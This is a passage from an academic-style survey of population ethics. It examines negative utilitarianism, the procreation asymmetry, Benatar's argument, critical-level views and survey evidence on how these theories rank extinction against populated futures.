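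These reasons are good ones for anyone deciding what to do now, but they depend on the facts. They don't apply to a button that would painlessly and permanently end all life in the universe, a case one reader put to a commenter who thinks coming into existence is bad. Negative utilitarians who would refuse to press the button need a moral rule against pressing it in addition to their axiology.

### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

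On a less extreme view, happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for the worst suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) examines the claim that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes an outcome worse, no matter how many wonderful lives are added with it. This view is called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

Mogensen doubts that Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas supports the claim. The city's happiness depends on one child's misery in a locked room, and a few citizens walk away when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city is wronging the child. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing the child would happen to destroy the city's happiness,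 he no longer finds it obvious that the happiness should be sacrificed.

He finds a better argument, which has five premises. A tortured life here means one of extreme agony, and a lousy life means one just short of being worth living.

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over along a chain of comparisons.
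- Separability: adding the same people to two populations doesn't change how the two compare.
- Agony over numbers: some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- Outweighing: however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the outcome worse than adding nobody.

The first stage of the argument shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose this were false. Then, by completeness, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say a thousand. By separability, two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life and a thousand lousy ones, which would be at least as good as two thousand lousy lives. By transitivity, two tortured lives would therefore be at least as good as two thousand lousy ones. Repeating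 these steps would make ten billion tortured lives at least as good as ten trillion lousy lives, which contradicts the fourth premise.

The second stage starts with Extinction and adds Flourishing. By the outweighing premise, also adding some number of lousy lives, perhaps a million, would make the outcome worse than Extinction. But one tortured life is worse than a million lousy ones, so Flourishing plus one tortured life is also worse than Extinction. The same reasoning applies if Flourishing has a trillion times as many people.

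This conclusion seems to favour extinction, since somebody in the future will almost certainly have a terrible life. Mogensen replies that we could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. He adds that the conclusion concerns only value, so people may have other strong reasons to preserve humanity. He expects many readers to remain unwilling to accept the conclusion, and looks for a premise to reject.

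He can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would mean that whether people should have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Completeness is easier to reject, because some populations may not be comparable, but only the first stage of the argument uses it. Without completeness, it still follows that there is some number of tortured lives that no number of good lives can outweigh. One estimate of the expected number of future people is 10^28. If the threshold is ten billion tortured lives, the expected number of such lives would stay below it only if each person's chance of living one were less than one in 10^18.

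The total view rejects the fourth premise. If a tortured life is worth -10,000 and a lousy one -1, ten billion tortured lives total -10^14, and any number of lousy lives greater than 10^14 is worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and Mogensen suggests that his argument is a reason to accept it. If huge numbers of lousy lives and tortured lives were merely incomparable, and the other premises held, the instant disappearance of all sentient life would still not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also contained.

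### Welfare in two dimensions

In his 2023 report, Mogensen calls a nearly identical version of the outweighing premise the negative balancing principle. The principle is false on the lexical total view, which adds up everyone's welfare as the total view does but uses a pair of numbers for each life. The first number measures deep and important goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and the second measures more trivial pleasures and pains. We add the first numbers together and the second numbers together, so (2, 5) + (1, -8) = (3, -3). The total with the higher first number is better, and the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal.

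Suppose an excellent life is (1, 0), a tortured life (-1, 0), a slightly good life (0, 1) and a lousy life (0, -1). Extinction is (0, 0).

| Population | Total | Compared with Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 excellent life, a trillion lousy lives | (1, -10^12) | better |
| 1 tortured life, a trillion slightly good lives | (-1, 10^12) | worse |
| 2 excellent lives, 1 tortured life | (1, 0) | better |
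| 1 excellent life, 1 tortured life, 1 lousy life | (0, -1) | worse |

The first row contradicts the negative balancing principle, since no number of lousy lives can outweigh the excellent one. The view still fits the premise that agony outweighs numbers, because a tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. But two excellent lives can make up for a tortured life, so Mogensen's conclusion doesn't follow. On this view, a world with some terrible suffering can be better than an empty one.

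The negative balancing principle could affect how we judge humanity's treatment of animals. Mogensen discusses the chickens that American farms raise for meat, nearly nine billion in 2007. Some writers consider their lives the most wretched of any farm animal's, while Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who assessed broiler farms, think their lives are worth living. Mogensen suggests that if the lives are not worth living, they may fall only just short, in which case the best human lives could outweigh any number of them. But if the principle is true, enough of these chickens' lives would outweigh all the good in human life.

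The result depends on which of the two numbers represents the chickens' pain. If each chicken's life is (0, -1), no number of chickens can outweigh one excellent human life. If it is (-0.001, 0), just over a thousand can. The philosopher Jacob Nebel softens this boundary by letting the first number override the second only when the difference in the first exceeds some minimum. For smaller differences he allows limited trade-offs, but as a result some populations can't be compared.

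Lexical views also face a problem with risk. If we average pairs as we average ordinary values, a one-in-a-billion chance of an excellent life is worth (10^-9, 0), which ranks above the certainty of a trillion slightly good lives. Mogensen sets this objection aside because his fourth premise is lexical, so anyone who finds the objection decisive can reject that premise.

### How much happiness people require

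In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 Americans in total. In the first three, participants imagined a world of happy and unhappy people and said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. A strict negative utilitarian would answer 100%. On the total view, just over 50% is enough if the happiness and suffering are equally intense.

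| Experiment | Happiness and suffering | Average percentage required |
|---|---|---|
| First (474 people) | like falling in love, and like torture | 76% |
| Second (356 people) | both extreme | 72% |
| Second | mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% |
| Second | extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% |
| Second | both mild | 65% |
| Third (278 people) | both mild and exactly equal in intensity | 62% |

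In the first and third experiments, other participants said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy for their lives to be worthwhile overall. Their answers averaged 75% and 60%, almost the same as for populations.

People may have required so much happiness in the first experiment because torture seems more intense than falling in love. The third experiment is better evidence that they give suffering extra moral weight. Participants had to accept that an hour of the happiness followed by an hour of the suffering would feel neutral overall, and they still required, on average, about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. But the most common answer was that 51% of people must be happy, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a believer in the total view would.

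The results of the second experiment fit no simple weighting. Its scale ran from -100 to +100, with very mild states at -1 and +1. If participants took mild and extreme to mean those values, then on the total view a world with mild happiness and extreme suffering would need 99% happy people, but participants required only 82%. A world with extreme happiness and mild suffering would need about 1%, but they required 62%. They seem to have responded much more to the proportion of happy people than to the amount of happiness.

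Whether Unequal ranks above Extinction still depends on the size of the asymmetry. Unequal contains 900 units of happiness and 500 of suffering, so it ranks higher only if suffering counts less than 1.8 times as much as happiness. The third experiment's ratio gives it a value of about +90, while the first experiment's ratio, about 3.1, gives it -650. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to people's evaluations of their own lives in the World Happiness Report and finds a negative total for humanity. That result is only as reliable as the ratio and the zero point chosen for those evaluations.

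### Adding people to empty and miserable worlds

Two further experiments tested more directly whether people think an empty world can be improved on. In one, 369 participants considered adding one person, either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, to an empty world or to a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding a happy person to the empty world scored 5.6 on average, and adding an unhappy person scored 2.4. For the full world, the scores were 4.7 and 3.1. In the other experiment, 157 participants considered a world of a million neutral people, and the average scores were 5.1 for adding a happy person and 3.1 for adding an unhappy one. So participants thought one happy person made an empty world better. They also judged the happy addition about as good as the unhappy one was bad, with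 no sign of the extra weight that participants in the earlier experiments gave to suffering.

The same asymmetry appeared when Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size. With happy inhabitants, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. With unhappy inhabitants, they always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from such findings that ordinary people's views support focusing on preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings. Worries about crowding may explain part of the pattern, since some participants mentioned them even though the instructions ruled out overpopulation. The typical participant also chose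 100 as the ideal size for an unhappy civilisation, whereas a negative utilitarian would choose zero.

The last three experiments set average welfare against total welfare. In the first, 825 participants compared either two happy populations or two unhappy ones. Those comparing happy populations tended to prefer 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 at +40, and those comparing unhappy ones tended to prefer 6,000 people at -40 to 4,000 at -60. Total welfare is equal within each pair, but only 47% recognised this. In the next experiment, 213 participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with larger, less happy populations. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the 1,000, were roughly indifferent when the larger group was at +70, and preferred the 1,000 even to a billion people at +50. In the last experiment, 248 participants compared unhappy populations in the same way and were roughly indifferent between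 1,000 people at -100 and a billion at -50.

In the final experiment, with 482 participants, one group compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at -100 with the same civilisation plus another 1,000 people at -10, -50 or -90. All these lives are worse than nothing. Adding 1,000 people at -10 lowers the total from -100,000 to -110,000 but raises the average from -100 to -55. On average, participants preferred the larger civilisation in all three cases. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for the better average) to 7 (strong preference for the better total), with 4 meaning no preference, participants who went by intuition averaged 2.3 for the addition at -10 and 3.3 for the addition at -90. Instructions to reflect carefully made no significant difference for these unhappy populations.

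Yet the same participants, when asked in general terms, said it would be bad for new people with lives not worth living to come into existence, even if those people were less unhappy than the average. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants judged each civilisation as a whole and didn't think of the larger one as the smaller one with more unhappy people added. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* proposes testing whether people keep their preferences when they have a third population to choose from and learn what those preferences imply.

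## The view that future lives that never begin are no loss

Negative utilitarianism gives no weight to anyone's happiness. A milder and more popular view gives full weight to the happiness of people who will exist anyway, but denies that creating more happy people makes the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized it as "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, extinction would be no loss to the people who would otherwise have been born, because they would never exist.

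### Making people happy and making happy people

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds this intuition in how economists value road safety. People who survive because the roads are safer often go on to have children, who have children of their own. The total welfare of these descendants will generally be much greater than that of the people saved, yet Broome knows of no economist who counts it. A shortage of resources can't explain the omission, because people whose lives are prolonged also use up resources, and society still works hard to keep them alive. Broome concludes that most people regard an added life as neutral in itself.

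The principle of neutrality, a precise version of this view, is that adding a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse, leaving aside its effects on others. The procreation asymmetry combines this with the claim that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) credits Narveson with first discussing the asymmetry, in 1967, and Jeff McMahan with naming it. Broome works with a weaker form of neutrality, on which an added life is neutral if its welfare falls within some range. The range might have a top, so that adding an extremely good life would still be an improvement.

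The usual defence of this view is that someone who would have been happy but is never created isn't a victim, a point that minimalist axiologies also rely on. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, puts this in terms of complaints, which only people created with bad lives have. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* adds that on some theories happiness is just the absence of cravings and frustrations, so a happy life contributes nothing positive. That argument will persuade only people who already accept such a theory.

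Frick compares well-being to promises. People have reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make extra promises in order to keep them. Likewise, they might have reason to make people happy if those people exist, but no reason to create people in order to make them happy. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that breaking a promise is bad, while keeping one is merely neutral. If happiness worked the same way, even the best possible life would be merely neutral, which is hard to believe of a life full of love and achievement.

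Not everyone shares this intuition, either. In a survey by Caviola and colleagues, American respondents thought, on average, that adding one extremely happy person to an empty world made it better.

### When only the manner of extinction matters

Someone who thinks unborn people are no loss may adopt the equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. On this view, a war that kills everyone is terrible because of the suffering and early deaths, but nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably. Narveson accepted this conclusion. Parfit compared a war that kills everyone with one that kills 99% of people. On the equivalence view, the first is worse because more people die, and the absence of descendants doesn't make it any worse.

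One argument for this view relies on a principle Parfit discussed, that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) suggests that this principle may explain the common reaction to extinction, because people tend to picture painful deaths. He thinks the principle misses an impersonal loss. Following McMahan, he holds that creating someone with a good life benefits them, even though they would not otherwise have been worse off, and that a history with fewer such benefits is worse.

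If existing can never be worse for a person than not existing, then Dystopia is worse for nobody than Extinction, so the principle also implies that Dystopia can't be worse. But Da Silva finds it implausible to deny that extinction now would be better than a million years of lives not worth living.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that we can compare a person's life with never existing as long as that person exists. A citizen of Dystopia can truly say that her life is worse for her than never existing. It doesn't follow that she would have been better off if she had never existed, since nothing would then have been better or worse for her. In Extinction, there is nobody for whom never existing is worse. But a citizen of Flourishing can also truly say that her life is better for her than never existing, so defenders of the asymmetry still have to explain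 why her benefit doesn't count when the Dystopian citizen's misery does.

### Holtug's argument for extinction

Nils Holtug, whose argument Mogensen examines, imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children and carry on the human race. A few of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable. Under the procreation asymmetry, their misery counts against having children, but the happiness of all the others doesn't count in favor. So it would apparently be better to let humanity die out.

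In the running example, the ten people at -50 in Unequal would count for -500 in total and the ninety at +10 would count for nothing, so Unequal would rank below Extinction. Even Flourishing would rank below Extinction if we added one life at -1. This is close to negative utilitarianism, though the asymmetry applies to whole lives rather than to each experience. A happy person's toothache doesn't make her existence bad, so Flourishing without the extra life would not rank below Extinction.

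The argument assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing adds up to a bad thing. Frick calls this the decomposition principle. Drawing on Broome, Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts the asymmetry has strong independent reasons to reject this principle, even though it sounds obvious.

### What "neutral" can mean

In a hypothetical world, one person, Afryea, has a lifetime welfare of 5, and a second person, Beom-seok, might be added. The three possibilities are (5, –), (5, 5) and (5, 6), where the dash means that Beom-seok never exists.

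Suppose "neutral" means that the larger population is exactly as good as the smaller one. Then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are each exactly as good as (5, –), and therefore exactly as good as each other. But the same two people live in both, and (5, 6) is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea, so this reading fails.

The alternative is that the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor exactly as good. Broome calls such outcomes incommensurate. Unlike being exactly as good, being incommensurate isn't transitive, so (5, 5) and (5, 6) can both be incommensurate with (5, –) even though (5, 6) is better than (5, 5).

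The second reading avoids the contradiction but has a surprising consequence when someone is added and something else changes too. The table shows three of Mogensen's cases. In cases with a third person, that person is called Csaba.

| Case | Starting point | After a neutral addition | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea loses 1 | (5, –) | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| One added life is miserable | (5, –, –) | (5, 1, 1) | (5, -1, 5) |
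| Afryea gains 1 | (5, –) | (5, 5) | (6, 1) |

In the first case, neutrality implies that (5, 1) isn't worse than (5, –). And (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same people have a higher total, shared equally. So (4, 4) can't be worse than (5, –), because otherwise (5, 1) would be too. Yet the only differences between (5, –) and (4, 4) are a loss to Afryea, which is bad, and the addition of Beom-seok, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can neutralise bad things.

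The second case applies to Holtug's argument. Neutrality implies that (5, 1, 1) isn't worse than (5, –, –). If (5, -1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1), because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2, then (5, -1, 5) isn't worse than (5, –, –) either. Adding one miserable life and one good one then doesn't make the outcome worse, so the asymmetry by itself doesn't imply that a future with some miserable people is worse than extinction.

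This case depends on accepting the trade between Csaba and Beom-seok. Someone who thinks it is never an improvement to push one person below zero for another's benefit could reject the trade and still rank every future with a miserable person below extinction. But that ranking requires a belief about misery in addition to the asymmetry. Mogensen claims that the trade is plausible and at least consistent with the asymmetry, and this consistency is enough to show that Holtug's conclusion doesn't follow.

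Greedy neutrality also weakens the case for survival. In the third case, (5, 5) isn't better than (5, –), and (6, 1) is worse than (5, 5), so (6, 1) isn't better than (5, –). The added life cancels Afryea's gain. Suppose someone accepts the asymmetry but thinks humanity should continue for other reasons, such as its value as a species. Adding billions of neutral lives could cancel that value in the same way, even if every one of them were well worth living.

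The equivalence view has a similar problem. If we read the third case backwards, from (6, 1) to (5, –), Afryea suffers a loss and Beom-seok never exists, yet the result isn't worse. A catastrophe that harmed everyone alive and also prevented a vast number of good lives might therefore not be worse than survival. On the equivalence view, the deaths were supposed to count in full and the missing descendants not at all, but that requires the same decomposition principle as Holtug's argument.

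### Who gives up what

Broome keeps the decomposition principle and gives up the neutral range. He thinks greedy neutrality leads to absurd results on large questions, and his main example is global warming. He expects it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for centuries. It will also change the number of people who ever live, perhaps by more than the number it kills, since each person starts a line of descendants. If that change is neutral and greedy, it may well cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming will probably not be bad overall. The same would apply to tax policy or anything else that affects how many children people have.

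Broome's own conclusion is also uncomfortable, because it allows at most one welfare level at which adding a person is neutral. Nearly every change in population is then good or bad, and often matters more than everything else about a policy. Discounting future welfare would shrink these effects, but it would also make deaths in Caesar's wars count for hugely more than deaths in the Second World War just because they came earlier, which Broome finds incredible. As Frick notes, Broome doesn't claim to know that extinction would be bad. He doesn't know where the neutral level lies, so he can't be sure whether the missing lives would have improved the world, though he is inclined to think so.

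Rabinowicz gives up the decomposition principle instead. He distinguishes two senses of "neutral". If a neutral change leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then combining it with a bad change should make the world worse. But adding a person is neutral only in the sense that the resulting world is neither better nor worse, and there is no reason to expect that combining this kind of change with a bad one will always make the world worse.

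Broome had also objected that the incommensurateness needs explaining. In the standard example of incommensurate options, Sartre's student must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French, which realise very different values. Adding one more happy person to the world doesn't seem to involve a conflict of values. Rabinowicz answers by defining betterness in terms of preference. One outcome is better than another if people are required to prefer it, and two outcomes are "on a par" if it is permissible to prefer either one. So if it is permissible to prefer either the larger or the smaller population, the two are incommensurate even though no values conflict.

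Rabinowicz adds that Broome's view produces just as much indecision. Suppose that in one world Adam has a life at level 30 and Eve one at 40, while in another they and a hundred added people all have lives at 3. Broome would subtract the neutral level from the level of each life and add up the results, but he thinks the neutral level is indeterminate. If it is 1, the small population scores 68 and the large one 204. If it is 3, they score 64 and 0. So Broome can't say which world is better, and Rabinowicz sees no reason to find this indeterminacy more credible than incommensurateness.

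Frick and the philosopher Jacob Nebel also reject the decomposition principle. In later work, Frick tries to avoid greediness by making which outcome is better depend on the available options. He holds that (5, –) is better than (4, 4) when only those two are available. When (5, 1) is also available, choosing it would be unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4, and Frick thinks this injustice makes (5, 1) worse than (5, –). Mogensen replies that the outcomes might come about without anyone choosing, and it is hard to see why (4, 4) should be worse than (5, –) only if someone chooses.

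Rabinowicz seems right that "neither better nor worse" never implied that added lives could be ignored. But much of the intuition's appeal was that it seemed to let people ignore them. If Rabinowicz's reply succeeds, economists can no longer use neutrality to justify leaving descendants out of the value of road safety, and nobody can use it to justify leaving future generations out of the value of preventing extinction.

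Broome suggests that part of the intuition may still be true as a claim about duty. Even if a couple could make the world better by having a child, they might do nothing wrong by remaining childless.

### Benatar's asymmetry of pleasure and pain

The philosopher David Benatar reaches a more extreme conclusion, that coming into existence is always a net harm and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure within a single life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless somebody is deprived of it.

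Suppose Csaba's life would have two periods, a blissful one at +5 and a mildly painful one at -1. Benatar compares this life with Csaba never existing. The pain makes the life worse in one respect, and on Benatar's asymmetry the bliss doesn't make it better in any respect. He concludes that the life is worse for Csaba overall and that, since every life contains some pain, the same goes for everyone.

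Mogensen points out that this is the decomposition principle again, applied to the parts of a life. Csaba could instead have a life with a mild pleasure of +1 in each period and no pain. Benatar says such a life is neither a harm nor a benefit, and we should be indifferent between it and never existing. But a life of +5 and -1 seems better for Csaba than one of +1 and +1, since the extra bliss more than makes up for the pain. If so, the life of +5 and -1 can't be worse for him than never existing.

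To escape this argument, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever better for someone to suffer at one time for greater happiness at another, as when a hiker endures a hard climb for the view. He also faces a problem if by "indifferent" he means that the painless life is exactly as good as never existing. The life of +5 and -1 would then be better than never existing, and he would have to say that a painless life at +2 in each period is no better than one at +1.

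The objection does not affect Benatar's other argument, that people overestimate how good their lives are. If he is right, many lives that seem worth living may not be.

### Why no single number fits Extinction

If adding good lives is neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as adding none, then Extinction can't be compared with Flourishing or with Mediocre, where all the lives are also worth living. Any number we gave Extinction would be above, below or equal to Flourishing's 2000, so it would misrepresent this view. Zero, for example, would make Extinction worse than both worlds, and 1000 would place it between them.

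The populated worlds can still be compared with each other. Frick holds that welfare matters on condition that somebody exists, but that it doesn't matter who. He would prefer a world where two people each have a welfare of 5 to one where the first person still has 5 but the second is replaced by someone with 3. For the same reason, Flourishing is better than Mediocre even if the two worlds contain entirely different people.

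Dystopia is worse than Extinction, because it adds only lives not worth living and nothing neutral to cancel them. Unequal isn't better than Extinction, since Flourishing is better than Unequal but not better than Extinction. Whether Unequal is worse than Extinction depends on how it compares with Mediocre. If Unequal is better than Mediocre, as the total view implies, it can't be worse than Extinction. Someone who thinks the ten dreadful lives make Unequal worse than Mediocre can rank it below Extinction.

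Rabinowicz's account suggests a way to work with this. Suppose one permissible ranking values Extinction at 0 and another values it at 3000, above Flourishing, and both give the populated worlds their usual values. Moving one percentage point of probability from Extinction to Flourishing adds 20 on the first ranking and subtracts 10 on the second, so the change is neither better nor worse. Moving a point from Dystopia to Flourishing adds 30 on both. The foundation's two programmes do equal good if every catastrophe is worth zero, but here only the one that reduces the risk of dystopia is an improvement on both rankings.

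### The asymmetry under uncertainty

Real choices have uncertain outcomes, but Thomas observes that existing theories of the asymmetry almost entirely ignore risk. He states the asymmetry as a claim about what people ought to do: they ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and they are permitted but not required to create people who would certainly have good ones. Two of his cases show what a full theory has to settle. In both, Adam represents the present generation and has a life whose value is 10.

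In the first case, the alternative to creating nobody is to create Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a life at -1. Only Abel would have a complaint, but Thomas isn't convinced that humanity should therefore create none of them. He borrows a distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require anyone to create them, but they might justify creating all three, despite Abel's misery.

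In the second case, all three new people would have good lives, but creating them would reduce Adam's welfare to 9. On a "hard" view, it would be wrong to harm Adam in this way. On a "soft" view, the good lives could justify the harm, just as they justified Abel's.

On a hard view, "ought to choose" is not transitive. One ought to choose (5, –) over (4, 4), to spare Afryea the loss, and (4, 4) over (5, 1), because it has the higher total for the same people. But either choice is permitted between (5, –) and (5, 1). Expected utility theory requires transitivity, so this is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it. Thomas suggests borrowing methods that voting theorists developed for majorities with similar cycles, and otherwise considers only choices between two options.

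He proposes three principles that together reduce every risky choice to a choice without risk. Suppose creating a possible person would give them a life at +20 if a coin lands heads and at -10 if it lands tails.

1. Doubling the number of people with the same interests makes no difference to what one ought to do. So we can add a second person with the same prospects.
2. What matters for each person is how likely each combination of results is, whichever side of the coin produces it. So we can swap heads and tails for the second person. Now, however the coin lands, one person has +20 and the other has -10.
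3. Within each result of the coin toss, it doesn't matter who gets what. So the gamble is equivalent to creating one person at +20 and one at -10 for certain.

A view that allows people to create a mixture of good and bad lives must therefore allow some gambles with a single life and, by the same reasoning, some gambles with the whole future.

Thomas develops one such theory in detail. It is hard, it permits mixtures that leave existing people no worse off, and it is "wide", meaning it counts improvements in future lives even when different people end up living them. The theory adds up the effect on people who will exist either way, the difference in welfare between the people who exist only under one option and an equal number who exist only under the other, and the welfare of any surplus people, but only if that welfare is negative overall. Under uncertainty, it uses expected numbers and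 expected welfare instead of actual ones.

In the seven worlds, the theory values survival differently from the total view. If survival means an even chance of Flourishing or Dystopia, the expected welfare of the surplus people is 1000 - 500 = +500. The theory gives this no weight because it is positive, so the choice between survival and extinction depends only on the people alive today. If the chance of Flourishing is only 20%, the expected welfare is 400 - 800 = -400, which counts in full against survival. A cruder theory would value Flourishing at zero and Dystopia at -1000 before averaging, so it would oppose survival whenever there was any chance of Dystopia.

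The foundation's first programme, which moves a percentage point from Extinction to Flourishing, creates surplus people with good lives. On Thomas's theory, its only value is what it does for people now alive. The second programme replaces the victims of Dystopia with an equal number of happy people and is worth 30, the same as on the total view. A "narrow" theory doesn't require people to replace good lives with better ones if different people would live the better lives, but it would still count the misery avoided.

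Thomas concludes that the asymmetry doesn't make the distant future unimportant. Many versions can require sacrifices from the present generation, especially to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

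## How good lives must be for a populated world to rank above an empty one

On the total view, adding any life worth living improves the world, while on the procreation asymmetry it never does. Broome's view lies between these, with a single neutral level above which an added life improves the world. If that level is above zero, the point at which a life becomes worth living, then lives that fall between the two are worth living but make the world worse. A world made up entirely of such lives could rank below extinction.

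### A critical level above zero

In critical-level utilitarianism, the value of a world is the sum of (u - c) for everyone in it, where u is a person's lifetime welfare and c is a chosen critical level. An empty world has a value of 0. If c is zero, the formula gives the total view.

| World | Average welfare | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 20 | 2000 | 1500 |
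| Unequal | 4 | 400 | -100 |
| Mediocre | 2 | 200 | -300 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | -500 |
| Extinction | – | 0 | 0 |
| Machine world | – | 0 | 0 |
| Dystopia | -10 | -1000 | -1500 |

The five populated worlds have a hundred people each, so they all lose 500 and stay in the same order. The two empty worlds rise to joint second. A populated world ranks above Extinction exactly when its average welfare is higher than c, so Mediocre ranks above it if c is below 2, and Unequal if c is below 4.

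This affects what the foundation should fund. Moving a percentage point of probability from Extinction to Flourishing is now worth 15 instead of 20, while moving a point from Dystopia to Flourishing is still worth 30. A shelter that moved a point from Extinction to Mediocre would have a value of -3, so building it would do harm.

The main reason to accept a positive critical level is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the total view's implication that, however good the lives in a population are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Flourishing has a total of 2000, so the total view ranks it below 200,001 people at +0.01, whose total is 2000.01. If the critical level c is 5, each of those people subtracts 4.99, so no number of them could make up for losing Flourishing.

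A positive level raises the welfare at which the problem occurs but does not remove it. With c still at 5, a world of 150,001 people at +5.01 is worth 1500.01, slightly more than Flourishing. Anyone who chooses 5 must believe that lives at +5.01 are good enough to make this ranking acceptable.

A second motive for using a critical level is that it favours long, unified lives over short or fragmented ones. On the total view, one long life at +10 is as good as two proportionally shorter lives at +5 each. If a critical level of 5 is subtracted from each life, the long life is worth 5 and the two short ones are worth 0. Mogensen attributes versions of this reasoning to Broome (2004) and to the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson (2005).

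Critical-level views also resemble the procreation asymmetry in that adding a bad life makes a world worse by more than adding an equally good life makes it better. If the critical level is 5, adding one life at +10 and one at -10 makes the world worse, because they contribute 5 and -15. But defenders of the asymmetry don't think it is bad to create someone with a life at +2, whereas on this view that life contributes -3 and makes the world worse.

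### The cost of a positive level

With c at 5, each person at +2 lowers the value of the world by 3, so a world of 501 such people has a value of -1503. That is worse than Dystopia, where a hundred people have lives at -10 and the total is -1500. A population in which every life is worth living can therefore be worse than one in which no life is, a kind of result that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion.

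The result is more troubling at the population sizes considered in existential-risk research. If 10^16 people lived on Earth over the next billion years, all at +2, their world's value would be -3 × 10^16. The value of a world with ten billion people at -1,000 would be about -10^13. The long, mildly pleasant future would therefore be roughly 3,000 times as bad as the horrific one.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, accept this implication but still defend positive critical levels. In their example the critical level c is 30, so adding one life at -30 is worth -60 and adding four lives at +10 is worth -80. They reply that a single life at +10 would have been better than the life at -30. The four lives rank lower, they argue, only because more people are added, and the view already implies that adding people at that welfare level is undesirable.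 This reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that adding people at +10 is bad.

They also argue that the sadistic conclusion will rarely affect which option is best. If some available option gives people an average above the critical level, the best option will also do so, and nobody needs to choose between many mildly good lives and a few terrible ones. That is reassuring when the outcomes are certain. But people who work on existential risk have to compare policies that change the probabilities of several bad outcomes, so the ranking of those outcomes matters. If the world of 501 people at +2 and Dystopia were both possible failures, moving probability from that world to Dystopia would count as an improvement.

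A range of critical levels might avoid both unwelcome conclusions. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under some plausible conditions, the critical levels must form an interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 5, and one world is better than another only if it has more value at every level in that interval. Flourishing is then better than Extinction, and Dystopia is worse. Mediocre is worth +200 at c = 0 and -300 at c = 5, so it is neither better nor worse than Extinction. A world with a huge number of barely good lives can't be better than Flourishing, because it has less value at c = 5, and it can't be worse than Dystopia, because it has more value at c = 0. However, this approach leads to the greedy neutrality that made Broome give up neutral ranges.

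### Why Euclid's welfare might matter

Blackorby and his co-authors support critical levels with an argument about people whom a decision doesn't affect. They adapt Parfit's example of a parent with a disabled child whose welfare would be zero without extra help. If the parent spends money on the child, the parent's welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the money on that one, the parent and second child each have a welfare of 6, and the first child has 0.

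Having the second child is better on the total view, by 12 to 11, but helping the first child is better when c is 2, by 7 to 6. Euclid, who died long ago, doesn't affect either ranking, because his welfare is the same whatever the parent does.

But suppose we rank worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, and Euclid is the only other person. If his life was at +4, the average is 5 when the parent helps the first child and 4 when the parent has a second, so helping the first child is better. If his life was at -10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better. It is hard to believe that the parent's choice should depend on how well Euclid lived. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995), an earlier paper by the same economists, starts from the principle that the welfare of the dead should make no difference, and derives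 a family of critical-level views from it. Some of these views give extra weight to people who are badly off.

The economists also prove that, given a few basic conditions, no ranking can do all of the following: avoid the repugnant conclusion, avoid the sadistic conclusion, never count adding a life with welfare below zero as an improvement, and ignore the welfare of people who are equally well off in both outcomes being compared.

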